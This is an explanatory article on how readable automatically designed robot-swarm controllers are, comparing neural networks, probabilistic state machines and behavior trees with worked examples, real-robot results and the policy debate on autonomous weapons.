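# Human-readable representations for automatically designed robot controllers

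## Automatic design of robot controllers and the reasons for wanting readable ones

In the automatic design of robot controllers, search software, rather than a human programmer, produces the controller, which is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. The controller may be a neural network, which stores its behavior in numerical weights, or something closer to what a programmer would write, such as a set of if-then rules, a state machine (a diagram of behaviors and the conditions for switching between them), a behavior tree (a branching structure of conditions and actions) or ordinary code. A search can produce any of these, but some are far easier for people to follow than others.

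Much of this work comes from swarm robotics, the study of robot groups without a central commander. Each robot acts on what it senses nearby, and usually all of them run the same controller. Ligot et al. (2020), in *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees*, consider swarms appealing for missions where single robots are likely to fail or communication is poor, because losing any single part of the group does not stop the work.

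Robot swarms are hard to design because the designer wants a collective behavior, such as all the robots gathering in one place, but can only program individual robots. Which robots meet, and when, varies by chance from run to run. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason nobody has found a general way to work back from the collective behavior to the rules for one robot. Programmers therefore write a rule, watch the swarm, and revise. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) describes this trial and error as labor-intensive and its results as suited to a single problem in a static environment.

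### The design loop

In automatic design, a computer does the trial and error. An engineer first chooses the representation, the form that every controller in the search will take. A candidate is a specific controller in that form. For example, if the representation is a neural network of fixed shape, a candidate is a list of weights.

The software copies the candidate into every robot of a simulated swarm and runs the mission. In the experiments of Ligot et al. the swarm consists of 20 e-pucks, two-wheeled robots about seven centimeters across, which start at random positions in a twelve-sided arena of 4.91 square meters and have 120 seconds to do their work. The software then computes the fitness, a score for the performance of the whole group. One of the missions is aggregation: the floor has two black areas, and the robots should all end up on the same one. Its fitness is

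F = max(N_left, N_right) / N,

where N_left and N_right are the numbers of robots on each area at the end and N is the size of the swarm. With 5 robots on the left area and 13 on the right, out of 20, the score is 0.65. In a foraging mission the fitness is simply the number of items that the robots bring to a nest.

EvoStick, a basic method that evolves neural networks to control robot swarms, starts with 100 random candidates. It runs each one ten times in simulation, because a poor controller can score well from a lucky starting position. It keeps the best 20 unchanged, replaces the other 80 with randomly altered copies of those 20, and tests the new set of 100 in the same way. Hasselmann and colleagues allowed each search 200,000 simulation runs, or 200 rounds of 1,000 runs. Engineers then load the best controller onto physical robots.

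Fitness depends only on what the swarm achieves, so this loop does not select for controllers that people can understand. Any readability in the winning controller must come from the representation the engineer chose at the start or from someone translating the controller afterwards.

### The reality gap

Controllers often do worse on real robots than in simulation. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap, and it can be large enough that the better of two controllers in simulation is the worse one on real robots. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, gathered 1,021 controllers with scores from physical robots from seven earlier studies and compared them in 43,520 pairs. Running the controllers again in the simulator used to design them identified the better of the two in 47% of the pairs, slightly less than the 50% expected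 from chance.

Overfitting is a more likely explanation for the drop in performance on real robots than a crude simulator. A search that tries many thousands of candidates ends up with ones that exploit quirks of whichever simulator it runs on. Simulators do have faults, and Hasselmann and colleagues noticed that simulated robots slid along walls and past each other where real ones got stuck. Yet a simple random walk, which no search had tuned, performed about equally well in simulation and in reality. Ligot and Birattari tested the simulator's role more directly. They used a second simulator with much heavier noise on the light sensors, and somewhat more on the wheels and on the detection of neighbors, and it predicted real performance clearly more accurately. If a crude simulator were the main problem, controllers that a search had designed in this second simulator should have transferred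 better, but they lost about as much performance as before.

A representation that can express almost any behavior can also express behaviors that work only because of a quirk of the simulator. To design controllers that also work outside the simulator, Francesca and colleagues, whose argument Ligot et al. take up, proposed restricting the search to combinations of behaviors that a person had written in advance. Controllers of this kind lose less performance on real robots than EvoStick's networks do. They are also much easier to read, which was a side benefit of the restriction.

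### A neural network with 50 weights

EvoStick's network is about as small as a useful neural controller can be. It has 24 sensor inputs and two outputs, one for the speed of each wheel. It has no intermediate, or hidden, layer, so every input connects directly to both outputs, which gives 48 weights. A bias node, a constant input that lets a wheel turn even when every sensor reads zero, adds two more, for a total of 50.

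| Input | Nodes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity of obstacles | 8 | 16 |
| Light | 8 | 16 |
| Color of the ground | 3 | 6 |
| Number of neighbors in range | 1 | 2 |
| Direction and closeness of neighbors | 4 | 8 |
| Bias (constant) | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 50 |

For each wheel the network multiplies every reading x by its weight w and adds up the products:

s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₄x₂₄.

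The sum s determines the speed of that wheel, up to 12 centimeters per second forward or backward. The search adjusts only the weights, each of which lies between −5 and 5. The network has no memory, so the same readings always produce the same speeds.

Anyone with a calculator can therefore work out what the robot will do with a given set of readings, but the 50 numbers don't show what purpose its actions serve. Whether it turns left or right depends on the difference between two sums, to which all the sensors contribute, and no weight represents a behavior such as "return to the nest". The inputs can also be misread. Four of them encode an arrow that points toward nearby robots, but when no robot is in range, the arrow by convention points straight ahead at a fixed length, so a weight that looks like a response to a neighbor in front also steers a robot that is alone.

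The robots' behavior also depends on feedback between them and the arena. The sensor values refresh every tenth of a second, and each movement changes what the robot senses next. In a two-minute run, 20 robots go through a total of 24,000 such steps, with each robot reacting to neighbors that run the same network. A list of the network's weights describes only the robots' side of this interaction.

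Larger networks add to the difficulty. *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms* adapts EvoStick to stigmergy, which is coordination through marks left in the environment. The adapted version, EvoPheromone, has 61 inputs and seven outputs, so it has 61 × 7 = 427 weights. The approach is still in use. Díez and Aznar, for example, evolve compact networks that steer from camera images.

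### Four things a reader may want

How readable a controller is depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Ligot et al. wrote a deliberately naive program as a baseline for the aggregation mission, in which the robot wanders and stops when it comes to a black spot. This program is a useful contrast to EvoStick.

An accident investigator wants to know why a robot acted as it did. With the naive program, the explanation is simply that the robot stopped because its ground sensor detected black. With EvoStick, a log of the sensor readings lets the investigator calculate exactly how much each input influenced each wheel, but the result is a sum of 25 terms, and it is hard to say whether such a sum was a good reason to turn.

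A person working next to a robot would want to be able to predict its next action. They could calculate it exactly from EvoStick's network with 50 multiplications. The naive program lets them predict it at a glance, but the robot turns for a random length of time after meeting an obstacle, so they can give only the odds of where it will head.

The person responsible for the mission cares most about predicting the collective behavior. Under the naive program, robots ignore one another except as obstacles. If each of the 20 robots settles on either black area with equal probability, independently of the rest, the larger group will average just under 12 robots, for a fitness of about 0.59. This estimate is rough because real robots get in each other's way, but it requires only reading the program and a little arithmetic. EvoStick's weights allow no comparable shortcut, so the practical option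 is to run the simulation. Group performance can also be predictable when individual movements are not. Nobody can predict the next turn of a robot on a random walk, but a swarm of random walkers was the only case in which Hasselmann and colleagues found that simulation reliably predicted group performance.

Finally, an engineer may want to change the controller with a predictable effect. Replacing "black" with "white" in the naive program makes the robots stop on white. Changing one of EvoStick's light-sensor weights has a less predictable effect, because it shifts a wheel speed whenever that sensor detects light, whether the robot is crossing open floor or squeezing past a wall. Even an edit that is easy to understand can have an unexpected effect on the group. For example, a rule meant to gather the robots by making each one stop only beside a robot that has already stopped would fail,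 because no robot would ever stop first.

### Simulatability

The usual technical term for part of this is simulatability, which comes from machine learning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and he separated several meanings, including this one. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton distinguished this from decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. EvoStick's network does fairly well on simulatability but badly on decomposability.

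Lipton conceded that "reasonable" time is subjective. The definition also covers two different quantities, the size of the whole model and the length of the calculation for one case. A decision tree may have thousands of branches although any single decision follows only a dozen of them, so a reader can easily trace one decision but cannot take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore concluded that rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable, despite their reputation for clarity, since a long enough rule list may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the definition and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Tests with human readers are needed to determine how deep is too deep.

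Lipton had in mind models that take one input and return one prediction. For robots, simulatability is a person's ability to work out from the controller what it will do in a given situation. This includes predicting the next action and, if a log exists, tracing a past one. It does not include predicting the collective behavior, which results from many controllers interacting.

### Who asks for readable controllers

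One common argument for readable controllers is based on trust. *Trust or Bust* (2024), a paper on autonomous weapons, argues that people need a deep understanding of how such systems work before they can trust them fully. Lipton was wary of this argument because, if trust means confidence that a system will perform well, good test results ought to be enough. Lipton argued that the real need for interpretability arises when the score a system was built to maximize differs from what people want from it in use. This applies to automatic design because a fitness function leaves out most of what its author cares about, and the reality gap makes even the score unreliable. A safety engineer therefore has reason to inspect the controller as well as its results.

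The most official demands come from the debate on autonomous weapons, where states negotiate in the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The provisional wording in the group's *Rolling text* (2025) treats predictability and understandability separately. One clause prohibits the use of such weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited". Under other clauses, states should ensure that the people in charge understand what the weapons can and cannot do, and should provide understandable interfaces. A system that nobody understands could meet the demand for predictability through long testing. The means proposed for understanding are also testing, instruction and training, none of which requires anyone to read a controller.

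A draft of July 2026 went further, with a paragraph that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability as four separate properties. The International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep that paragraph in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Group's chair said that the agreed measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons. Austria regretted that last-minute changes had removed important paragraphs. The review conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because of opposition from the United States and Russia, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference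 falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) questions whether such requirements would help, arguing that "predictability" is open to interpretation and that focusing on it is unlikely to prevent awful outcomes. The ambiguity is a real problem for swarms. A rule that demands predictable robots might refer to the next move of one robot or to the effect of the whole group, and a controller can meet one requirement but not the other.

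## Probabilistic finite-state machines built from ready-made behaviors

When a search can only combine behaviors that people have written, the controller needs a structure that determines which behavior runs when. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) uses a probabilistic finite-state machine for this. Chocolate, a method in the AutoMoDe (automatic modular design) family, assembles these machines for swarms of e-puck robots.

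### How the machine works

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and is in exactly one of them at any time. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) defines such a controller as a set of entries, each containing the current state, an observation, an action and the next state. This works when there are few possible observations. But an e-puck's light and proximity sensors return continuous values, which no list could cover, so the AutoMoDe machines use functions instead.

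Such a machine consists of a finite set of states Q, a starting state q₀, a behavior for each state, and a set of transitions (q, p, q′). A behavior is a procedure that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. Each transition leads from a state q to a state q′ and has a condition p that gives the probability p(x) that the transition becomes active when the sensors read x.

Every 100 milliseconds, the program runs the behavior of the current state, then checks every transition that leaves this state. If one is active, the machine changes state. If several are active, the program picks one at random, and if none is, the machine stays in its current state.

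Suppose a state has two outgoing transitions, each with a probability of 0.5. Each is the only active transition in a quarter of cycles. In another quarter both are active and one is picked at random, and in the remaining quarter neither is active. Each transition therefore takes place with a probability of 0.25 + 0.25/2 = 0.375 per cycle, not 0.5, so anyone reading the diagram has to consider all the arrows leaving a state together.

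The current state also serves as a small memory, which EvoStick's network lacks. A foraging robot on a gray floor can search for food in one state and head for the nest in another, even if its sensor readings are the same.

### Six behaviors, six conditions and a race

Chocolate has twelve modules to choose from. Six are behaviors, which Ligot et al. describe as follows:

| Behavior | Normal movement | Movement without a cue |
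|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Straight ahead; at an obstacle, turns on the spot for a random number of cycles | – |
| Stop | None | – |
| Phototaxis | Toward the light | Straight ahead, avoiding obstacles |
| Anti-phototaxis | Away from the light | Straight ahead, avoiding obstacles |
| Attraction | Toward neighboring robots | Straight ahead, avoiding obstacles |
| Repulsion | Away from neighboring robots | Straight ahead, avoiding obstacles |

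The other six modules are conditions. Black-floor, gray-floor and white-floor become true with probability β when the ground is the named color. Fixed-probability becomes true with probability β regardless of the sensor readings. Neighbor-count is more likely to become true when more robots are within range, and inverted-neighbor-count is less likely to. The search sets β and the other parameters separately for each use of a module.

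A machine may have at most four states, with at most four transitions leaving each. The same module can appear more than once. Even with these limits, there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, ways to assign modules to the 4 states and 16 transitions of a full-size machine, not counting the choices of parameter values and transition destinations.

Chocolate searches this space with Iterated F-race, an algorithm originally intended for tuning other optimization programs. It draws a set of machines at random and tests them all on the same series of starting arrangements. As results come in, it applies a Friedman test, which compares the machines' ranks on each arrangement rather than their raw scores. It eliminates any machine that does significantly worse than at least one other. Poor candidates therefore use few simulation runs, whereas EvoStick runs every candidate ten times. The race ends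 when one machine remains or the race has used its allotted runs. The algorithm then draws new machines, favoring ones that resemble the survivors, and races them in the same way, repeating this until it has used its whole budget of simulation runs.

Chocolate's repeated races produce better controllers than the single race used by its predecessor, Vanilla, which had the same modules and limits. Researchers have since tried other searches over the same kind of machine, including evolutionary algorithms in *AutoMoDe-Pomodoro* (2022), and Garzón Ramos, Pagnozzi and colleagues (2025) have applied Iterated F-race to missions with two design criteria. The method in *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots* (2024), in which robots herd other robots, still limits machines to four states and four outgoing transitions per state.

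### Reading a two-state machine

The naive aggregation program from the previous section is a machine of this type, with two states, exploration and stop, and a single transition with the condition black-floor. If β is less than 1, the robot may keep driving for a while after it reaches the black area.

Let E be the mean number of cycles the robot spends on black until it stops. One cycle always passes. With probability 1 − β the transition then fails to become active, and the robot is back where it began, with E cycles still to go on average. So

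E = 1 + (1 − β)E, which gives E = 1/β.

With β = 0.1, the robot stops after ten cycles on average, or one second. The machine does not record failed attempts, so if the robot leaves the black area and comes back, the expected remaining wait is still ten cycles.

This parameter affects where the robots end up. The black areas in the aggregation mission have a radius of 30 centimeters, and a robot crossing one through the center at its top speed of 12 centimeters per second spends 50 cycles on black. The chance that it crosses without stopping is (1 − β)⁵⁰, which is about 0.5% for β = 0.1 but 61% for β = 0.01. With β = 1, every robot stops as soon as it reaches the edge, where it may block those behind it.

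An example from Francesca and colleagues is only slightly larger, but its labels are easier to misread. It has two states, attraction and stop. A black floor always switches the robot from attraction to stop. The robot returns to attraction if the floor is gray, or with a fixed probability of 0.25 per cycle on any floor. On black, it therefore stands still for four cycles on average, then follows attraction for one cycle before stopping again. So it gradually moves toward its neighbors, although someone who glanced at the diagram might well conclude that it stays still on black.

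### Counting neighbors

The neighbor-count condition is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

p(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(η(ξ − n))).

Here n is the number of robots within range, ξ is the number at which the probability reaches one half, and η determines how steeply it rises. Inverted-neighbor-count uses 1 − p(n). The following values are for ξ = 5. The waits assume that the number of neighbors stays constant and that no other transition interferes.

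| Neighbors | Probability per cycle, η = 1 | Mean wait, η = 1 | Mean wait, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 15 seconds | 18 months |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.8 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.4 seconds | 5.6 seconds |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

Reading this condition as "at least five neighbors" is roughly right when η = 4 but badly wrong when η = 1, although the two diagrams differ only in that number. The program checks the condition ten times a second, so small probabilities add up quickly. With η = 1, a robot with three neighbors usually changes state within a second or so, and one with no neighbors has a 49% chance of doing so within ten seconds.

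### What the labels leave out

These machines are easier to follow than EvoStick's network because their most important settings have names, not because they have fewer settings. A full-size machine can have 72 settings (20 modules, 16 transition destinations and 36 numerical parameters), compared with 50 weights in the network.

The names stand for code that people wrote without a particular mission in mind, as *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* explains. The diagram is short because it leaves out all this code. If someone put EvoStick's entire network into a single state labeled "aggregate", the diagram would be one box with no arrows, but the robot would be no easier to understand.

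A label such as "attraction" therefore helps only a reader who knows what the module does. A reader can infer from the word that the robot approaches its neighbors, but not that a robot without neighbors drives straight ahead, or that every behavior except stop also steers around obstacles. A label can even be irrelevant to what the robot does. In one of the missions that Francesca and colleagues used, the robots must spread out into a connected network in an arena without a lamp. A search could use phototaxis there just to make robots drive straight, and a reader who looked for the role of light in the strategy would find none.

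The defense of this arrangement is that the modules' code is the same every time, so an engineer who has learned the twelve modules can read any machine that Chocolate produces, but must work out each new EvoStick network from scratch. Some evidence suggests that people can work with the modules. Francesca and colleagues asked five doctoral students, each with about two years of experience in swarm robotics, to design controllers by hand, with four hours for each mission. Each student could write any C++ code for one mission, but for another could only combine the modules, using a small language and a program that drew the resulting diagram. Across five missions with 20 real robots, the controllers built from modules did better, which surprised the students. Chocolate later outperformed the students' module-based controllers as well. But the students had revised their designs while watching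 the swarms in a simulator, so their success doesn't show that they could predict the collective behavior from the diagram.

Knowing the modules is also not enough to understand a controller when the robots send signals to each other. Gianduja, a method from *Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots*, adds messages to Chocolate, and the search determines what a message means. To understand why a robot reacts to a message, a reader has to look through the whole state machine and find the states in which other robots send it.

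### Neural networks inside the states

If the readability comes from the modules, replacing them with opaque ones should make the controller harder to read, even if the diagram stays the same. Ligot, Hasselmann and Birattari (2019) built controllers that allow this comparison in *AutoMoDe-Arlequin*, although their aim was to save human work. Their method, Arlequin, evolves a set of neural networks once, independently of any mission, then searches for a probabilistic finite-state machine that uses them as its behaviors. They compared it with Chocolate and EvoStick on real robots in an aggregation and a foraging mission, and called the preliminary results promising.

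An Arlequin diagram can have the same number of boxes and arrows as one from Chocolate, and it still shows the order in which behaviors can follow one another. But each behavior is a neural network, so an engineer who inspects it to learn how the robot responds to obstacles finds weights instead of a procedure written for that purpose. The engineer must instead run the network on its own, watch the robot and describe what it does. Because the networks are reusable, each needs to be described only once, but the description covers only the situations tested.

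Hasselmann extended this idea in Nata, which also generates the transition conditions automatically from the robot's available sensors. Its networks come from a quality-diversity algorithm, an evolutionary search that collects many different behaviors instead of a single best one. These behaviors don't come with names, so anyone who wants to name them has to observe what they do.

The opposite arrangement keeps the behaviors readable but uses a trained network to switch between them. *Ant-inspired Walling Strategies for Scalable Swarm Separation* (Kannapiran, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2025) simulates two groups of 30 robots that share a space and should stay apart. In one version, a hand-written state machine makes a robot stop and become part of a living wall when it meets a member of the other group. In another, the network chooses among four behaviors, such as standing still or avoiding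 the other group, based on the robot's seven nearest neighbors. When the groups started thoroughly mixed, the network reduced their overlap by 40–50% relative to the hand-written machine within the first 300 steps.

Kannapiran and colleagues write that their approach retains the interpretability of finite-state logic, but this is only partly true. An observer can tell that a robot is standing still to form a wall, but not why it began to do so, because the network makes that decision. The lack of hand-written transitions would probably matter more to an accident investigator than to a bystander.

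### State machines evolved from scratch

A search can also evolve the contents of the states along with the transitions, instead of using ready-made behaviors. König, Mostaghim and Schmeck (2009), in *Decentralized evolution of robotic behavior using finite state machines*, ran such a search on board the robots of a simulated swarm. Each robot kept a copy of the best controller it had found, and mutation spared the parts that had contributed to good behavior. The robots reliably learned to avoid collisions and to pass through a gate. König and colleagues considered the machines easier to analyze than neural networks, but their experiments compared ways of evolving controllers and did not measure how well people understood the machines.

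Evolved state machines don't necessarily perform as well as networks. Pintér-Bartha and colleagues compared the two in 2012 on moving toward a light, and the networks did better. Their state machines were Mealy machines, in which the action depends on both the current state and the sensor input.

The gap can disappear when a person supplies the structure. In *Evolving Controllers for a Transformable Wheel Mobile Robot*, Clark, Cissell and Moore (2018) designed a machine with the states forward, left and right for a simulated robot that had to visit four points. Evolution adjusted only the machine's speeds and thresholds and the robot's dimensions. Without obstacles, this machine and an evolved network both reached a fitness of 9.7 out of 10. The machine needed fewer than 10 rounds of evolution and the network about 120, but the machine started from hand-picked values that already worked.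 The network's strategy was also simple. It kept the right wheels at full speed and steered with the left ones, so the robot could turn only left. Clark and colleagues found this by plotting the wheel speeds, which was quicker than working it out from the network's weights, even though there were only 12.

*Evolving State Machines as Robot Controllers* (den Toom, 2019) tested ESMAC, the most detailed attempt to evolve whole machines, on a single simulated robot. Each state contains a neural network with no hidden layer. The network has 24 inputs, 12 for light and 12 for proximity, and two outputs, so it has 50 weights and biases, as many as EvoStick. Transitions depend on simple comparisons, such as whether a sensor reading is below 0.3, joined by "and" or "or". Den Toom hoped that evolution would divide a task into parts and give each part its own state, simple enough to understand by itself.

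The evolved controllers mostly stayed in one state. One task was to find a light and then get as far away from it as possible, which seems to require at least two states. The best three-state controllers spent 99.0% of their time in one state, and the best five-state controllers spent 99.9%. The robot did not master this task with any of the methods, including evolved networks. In a second task, reaching a light without hitting obstacles, only two of ten three-state controllers changed state in the arenas used for evolution. Den Toom also started the search from a hand-written machine with one state for approaching the light and two for avoiding obstacles. Within five generations, most of the controllers had lost the hand-written machine's state changes.

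This is probably because one state was enough to score well. The fitness function doesn't reward a sensible division of work among states, so the extra states remain in the diagram. The diagram shows three states and the transitions between them, but in practice a single network of 50 numbers drove the robot. Switching states may still have helped. With randomly placed obstacles, the two controllers that switched reached the light in 141 of 200 runs, compared with 121 for two that did not, but two controllers of each kind are too few to be sure.

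Den Toom then replaced the comparisons with a second network in each state, which scores all the states and selects the next one. The resulting controllers did use several states, but their transitions are harder to read. In one controller, the most-used state would drive the robot into a wall most of the time if it ran alone, and the controller worked only because other states took over before the collision. A reader who studied only that state would misunderstand how the robot behaves.

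Other methods obtain the states from examples of good behavior. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes one by Inala and colleagues, in which a "teacher" first searches for a sequence of actions that solves the task. A "student" then groups similar parts of the sequence into the states of a machine. The two steps alternate, and the teacher learns to avoid sequences that no state machine could reproduce. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) also looks for states in recordings of a robot's observations and movements. Because the states correspond to recurring phases of a successful run, they are less likely to go unused than those of ESMAC. People still supply part of the vocabulary. In an example with a car that has one vehicle in front and another behind, a person had already chosen and named the machine's four inputs: the distances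 to both vehicles, the car's position along one axis and its angle.

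## Behavior trees and how they compare with state machines and neural networks

Every state in a state machine contains the rules for leaving it, so anyone who adds a state must also work out how the others connect to it. If each of ten behaviors can switch to any other, the diagram needs 90 arrows. Computer game programmers ran into this problem before roboticists did, because walking and grasping are trivial in a virtual world and game characters soon had large repertoires (Ögren and Sprague, *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, 2022). Their solution was the behavior tree, in which a behavior does not refer to any other. It returns only a short status report, and the nodes above it determine what runs next.

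Behavior trees have since become common in robotics. Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, attribute this to the trees' readable, modular structure and quick reactions to change. They also note that an ordinary tree can adapt only in ways that someone has already built into its branches.

### The tick and the three return values

The program sends a signal called a tick from the root of the tree toward its leaves at a fixed rate (ten times a second on the e-puck). Each leaf is either a condition or an action. A condition checks something, such as the color of the floor, and returns success or failure. An action carries out one time step of a behavior and returns success if it has reached its goal, failure if it cannot reach it, and running if it is still under way.

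The inner nodes pass the tick to their children from left to right. A sequence moves on to the next child only if the current child succeeds, and a selector, or fallback, moves on only if the current child fails. Both types have a variant with memory, marked with an asterisk.

| Node | Moves to the next child after | Returns success when | If a child was running, the next tick starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
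| Sequence | Success | All children have succeeded | The first child |
| Selector | Failure | One child succeeds | The first child |
| Sequence* | Success | All children have succeeded | The running child |
| Selector* | Failure | One child succeeds | The running child |

Ögren and Sprague define a tree as a pair of functions (u, r). In a situation x, u(x) is the command to the motors and r(x) is the return value. A sequence of two trees, numbered 1 and 2, is then a new tree, numbered 0:

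(u₀(x), r₀(x)) = (u₂(x), r₂(x)) if r₁(x) = success, and (u₁(x), r₁(x)) otherwise.

For a selector, "failure" replaces "success" in the formula. The result is again a pair (u, r), so a large tree can replace a single action in a larger one.

### A small tree, traced tick by tick

Kuckling, van Pelt and Birattari (2022), in *AutoMoDe-Cedrata*, give a hand-written example for a mission in which robots must gather around a black spot. Its root is a selector with three branches:

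1. a sequence of the condition black-floor and the action emit-signal
2. a sequence of the condition gray-floor and the action meeting
3. the action exploration

Emit-signal stops the wheels, broadcasts a signal and always returns success. Meeting drives toward signaling robots and returns failure if none are in range. Exploration is a random walk that always returns running. The following trace assumes that the floor conditions have no random element.

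| Situation | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray floor, no signal | Black-floor fails | Gray-floor succeeds, meeting fails | Exploration is running | Wanders |
| Gray floor, a neighbor signals | Black-floor fails | Gray-floor succeeds, meeting is running | No tick | Drives toward the neighbor |
| Black floor | Black-floor and emit-signal succeed | No tick | No tick | Stands still and signals |
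| Pushed back onto gray, a neighbor signals | Black-floor fails | Gray-floor succeeds, meeting is running | No tick | Drives back |

The robot in the last row returns to the spot, although the tree has no rule for being pushed away, because each tick starts again from the left and responds to the current situation. The order of the branches also sets their priority, so a programmer can make the low-battery behavior interrupt everything else by adding one branch at the far left. A state machine would need a new arrow from every state.

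A small mark in the diagram can greatly change what the robot does. If the root were a selector*, which differs from a selector in the diagram only by an asterisk, the first tick on gray floor without a signal would reach exploration, which returns running. Every later tick would resume there, so the robot would wander for the rest of the mission and never check the floor again.

### What trees can and cannot express

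State machines can express every behavior that behavior trees can. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, proved that trees without memory can express less than state machines. Such a tree chooses its action from the current inputs alone, so it cannot carry out an instruction like "do A until it succeeds, then do B forever". If the inputs later match those at the start, the tree returns to A. Memory nodes make this instruction possible, but trees with them still cannot express some state machines, including one with just three actions.

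A behavior tree can imitate any state machine if its leaves can also read and write a variable. The variable holds the number of the current state, and each branch begins with a check such as "is the number 3?" Biggar and colleagues think this makes the tree harder to understand. The order of the branches no longer means anything, and no branch makes sense without the others, because what happens next depends on the number that branch writes. In such cases, they recommend drawing the state machine instead.

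The choice between behavior trees and state machines is therefore mostly about convenience. In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) gave a fetch-and-carry robot the same skills under both kinds of controller. The robot behaved the same way with either one, but the tree became easier to maintain than the state machine as the task grew more complex.

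### Reading a subtree by itself

Any part of a behavior tree that hangs from a single node is itself a complete behavior tree. Kuckling, Ligot and colleagues call this perhaps the most important property of behavior trees in *Behavior Trees as a Control Architecture in the Automatic Modular Design*, the first paper on Maple, a design method that assembles trees for robot swarms. They write that it lets engineers add, remove or change a subtree without having to account for new or missing interactions, and that it can make a tree easier to analyze.

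This is true of what a subtree does when it receives a tick, but not of when it receives one. Ögren and Sprague separate the two. The situations in which a subtree returns running, R, depend only on its own contents. The situations in which the tick reaches it, I, depend only on the nodes above it and to its left. The subtree controls the robot in the overlap,

Ω = I ∩ R.

In the example above, the exploration behavior by itself would make the robot always walk randomly. In the tree, it runs only when the robot is off the black spot and has no signal to follow, and a reader can learn these conditions only from the other two branches.

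Subtrees that work well separately can also fail when combined. Iovino and colleagues describe a robot that must hold a cube and be at the delivery point before it can put the cube down. One subtree drives to the delivery point and another fetches the cube. If the driving subtree comes first, the robot goes to the delivery point empty-handed and then sets off for the cube. As soon as it moves away, the condition "at the delivery point" fails and the driving subtree sends it back, so the robot goes back and forth forever. Neither subtree contains a mistake, and swapping their order solves the problem.

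Trees do have an advantage when someone wants to find out why a robot acted as it did. Ögren and Sprague show that, in a well-labeled tree, the path from an action up to the root reads as a chain of purposes: the robot is moving to the object in order to be near it, in order to grip it, in order to bring it to its goal. But people wrote those labels, and when a search assembles a tree from modules, only the leaves have names, so the reader has to work out the purpose of each inner node.

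### Behaviors that never finish

A behavior tree's logic depends on actions that end. Gripping a cube either succeeds or fails, but a swarm behavior such as "move toward neighbors" has no obvious end point. Chocolate's six behaviors continue until a transition interrupts them, so as actions in a tree they can return only "running".

Behaviors that never succeed or fail disable much of the tree. If two such behaviors are placed in a sequence or a selector, the second never runs, because a sequence moves on only when the first succeeds and a selector only when it fails. An inner node can then choose between behaviors only by using conditions.

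Maple can still use these behaviors because it restricts the shape of the tree. The root is a sequence* with at most four children. Each child is a selector with two leaves, a condition on the left and a behavior on the right. As long as the condition fails, the selector goes on to the behavior, which returns running. Once the condition succeeds, the root moves on to the next selector. The tree therefore reads as "do A₁ until C₁, then do A₂ until C₂", and so on. After the last condition succeeds, the next tick starts again at the first selector.

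This is essentially a state machine whose states form a ring, each with a single exit. Because the root has memory, the tree does not recheck earlier branches, so it lacks the constant reassessment that brought the robot back to the black spot in the trace. The tree is easy to read but still has pitfalls. The naive aggregation program, "wander until the floor is black, then stop", needs a second condition that never succeeds, or the robot will start wandering again. Fixed-probability with β = 0 would work. White-floor would too, because a robot standing on black never detects white, but a reader might then look for white floor's role in the strategy.

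### Maple, Chocolate and EvoStick on real robots

Ligot et al. compared Maple with Chocolate and with EvoStick's neural networks on foraging and aggregation missions. Maple and Chocolate use the same twelve modules and the same search algorithm, Iterated F-race, so any difference between them comes from the structure that combines the modules.

For the test on real robots, each method could use up to 50,000 simulation runs per search and produced ten controllers per mission. The researchers ran each controller once in simulation and once on 20 e-pucks. An overhead camera tracked the robots, and people intervened only to stand up robots that had tipped over.

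EvoStick did best in simulation but worse than both other methods on the real robots, where Maple and Chocolate performed about equally well. From the simulations alone, one would have concluded that making a controller readable reduces its performance. The reversal fits the overfitting explanation of the reality gap. The test does not show that using a tree or a state machine caused the difference, because EvoStick differs from the other two methods in its building blocks as well as its structure.

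Ligot et al. also varied the budget from 500 to 200,000 simulation runs. Maple did better than Chocolate when the budget was small, probably because it has far fewer controllers to search through. The search can choose the four behaviors and four conditions of a full-size Maple tree in 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) ways. A full-size Chocolate machine allows about two billion times as many.

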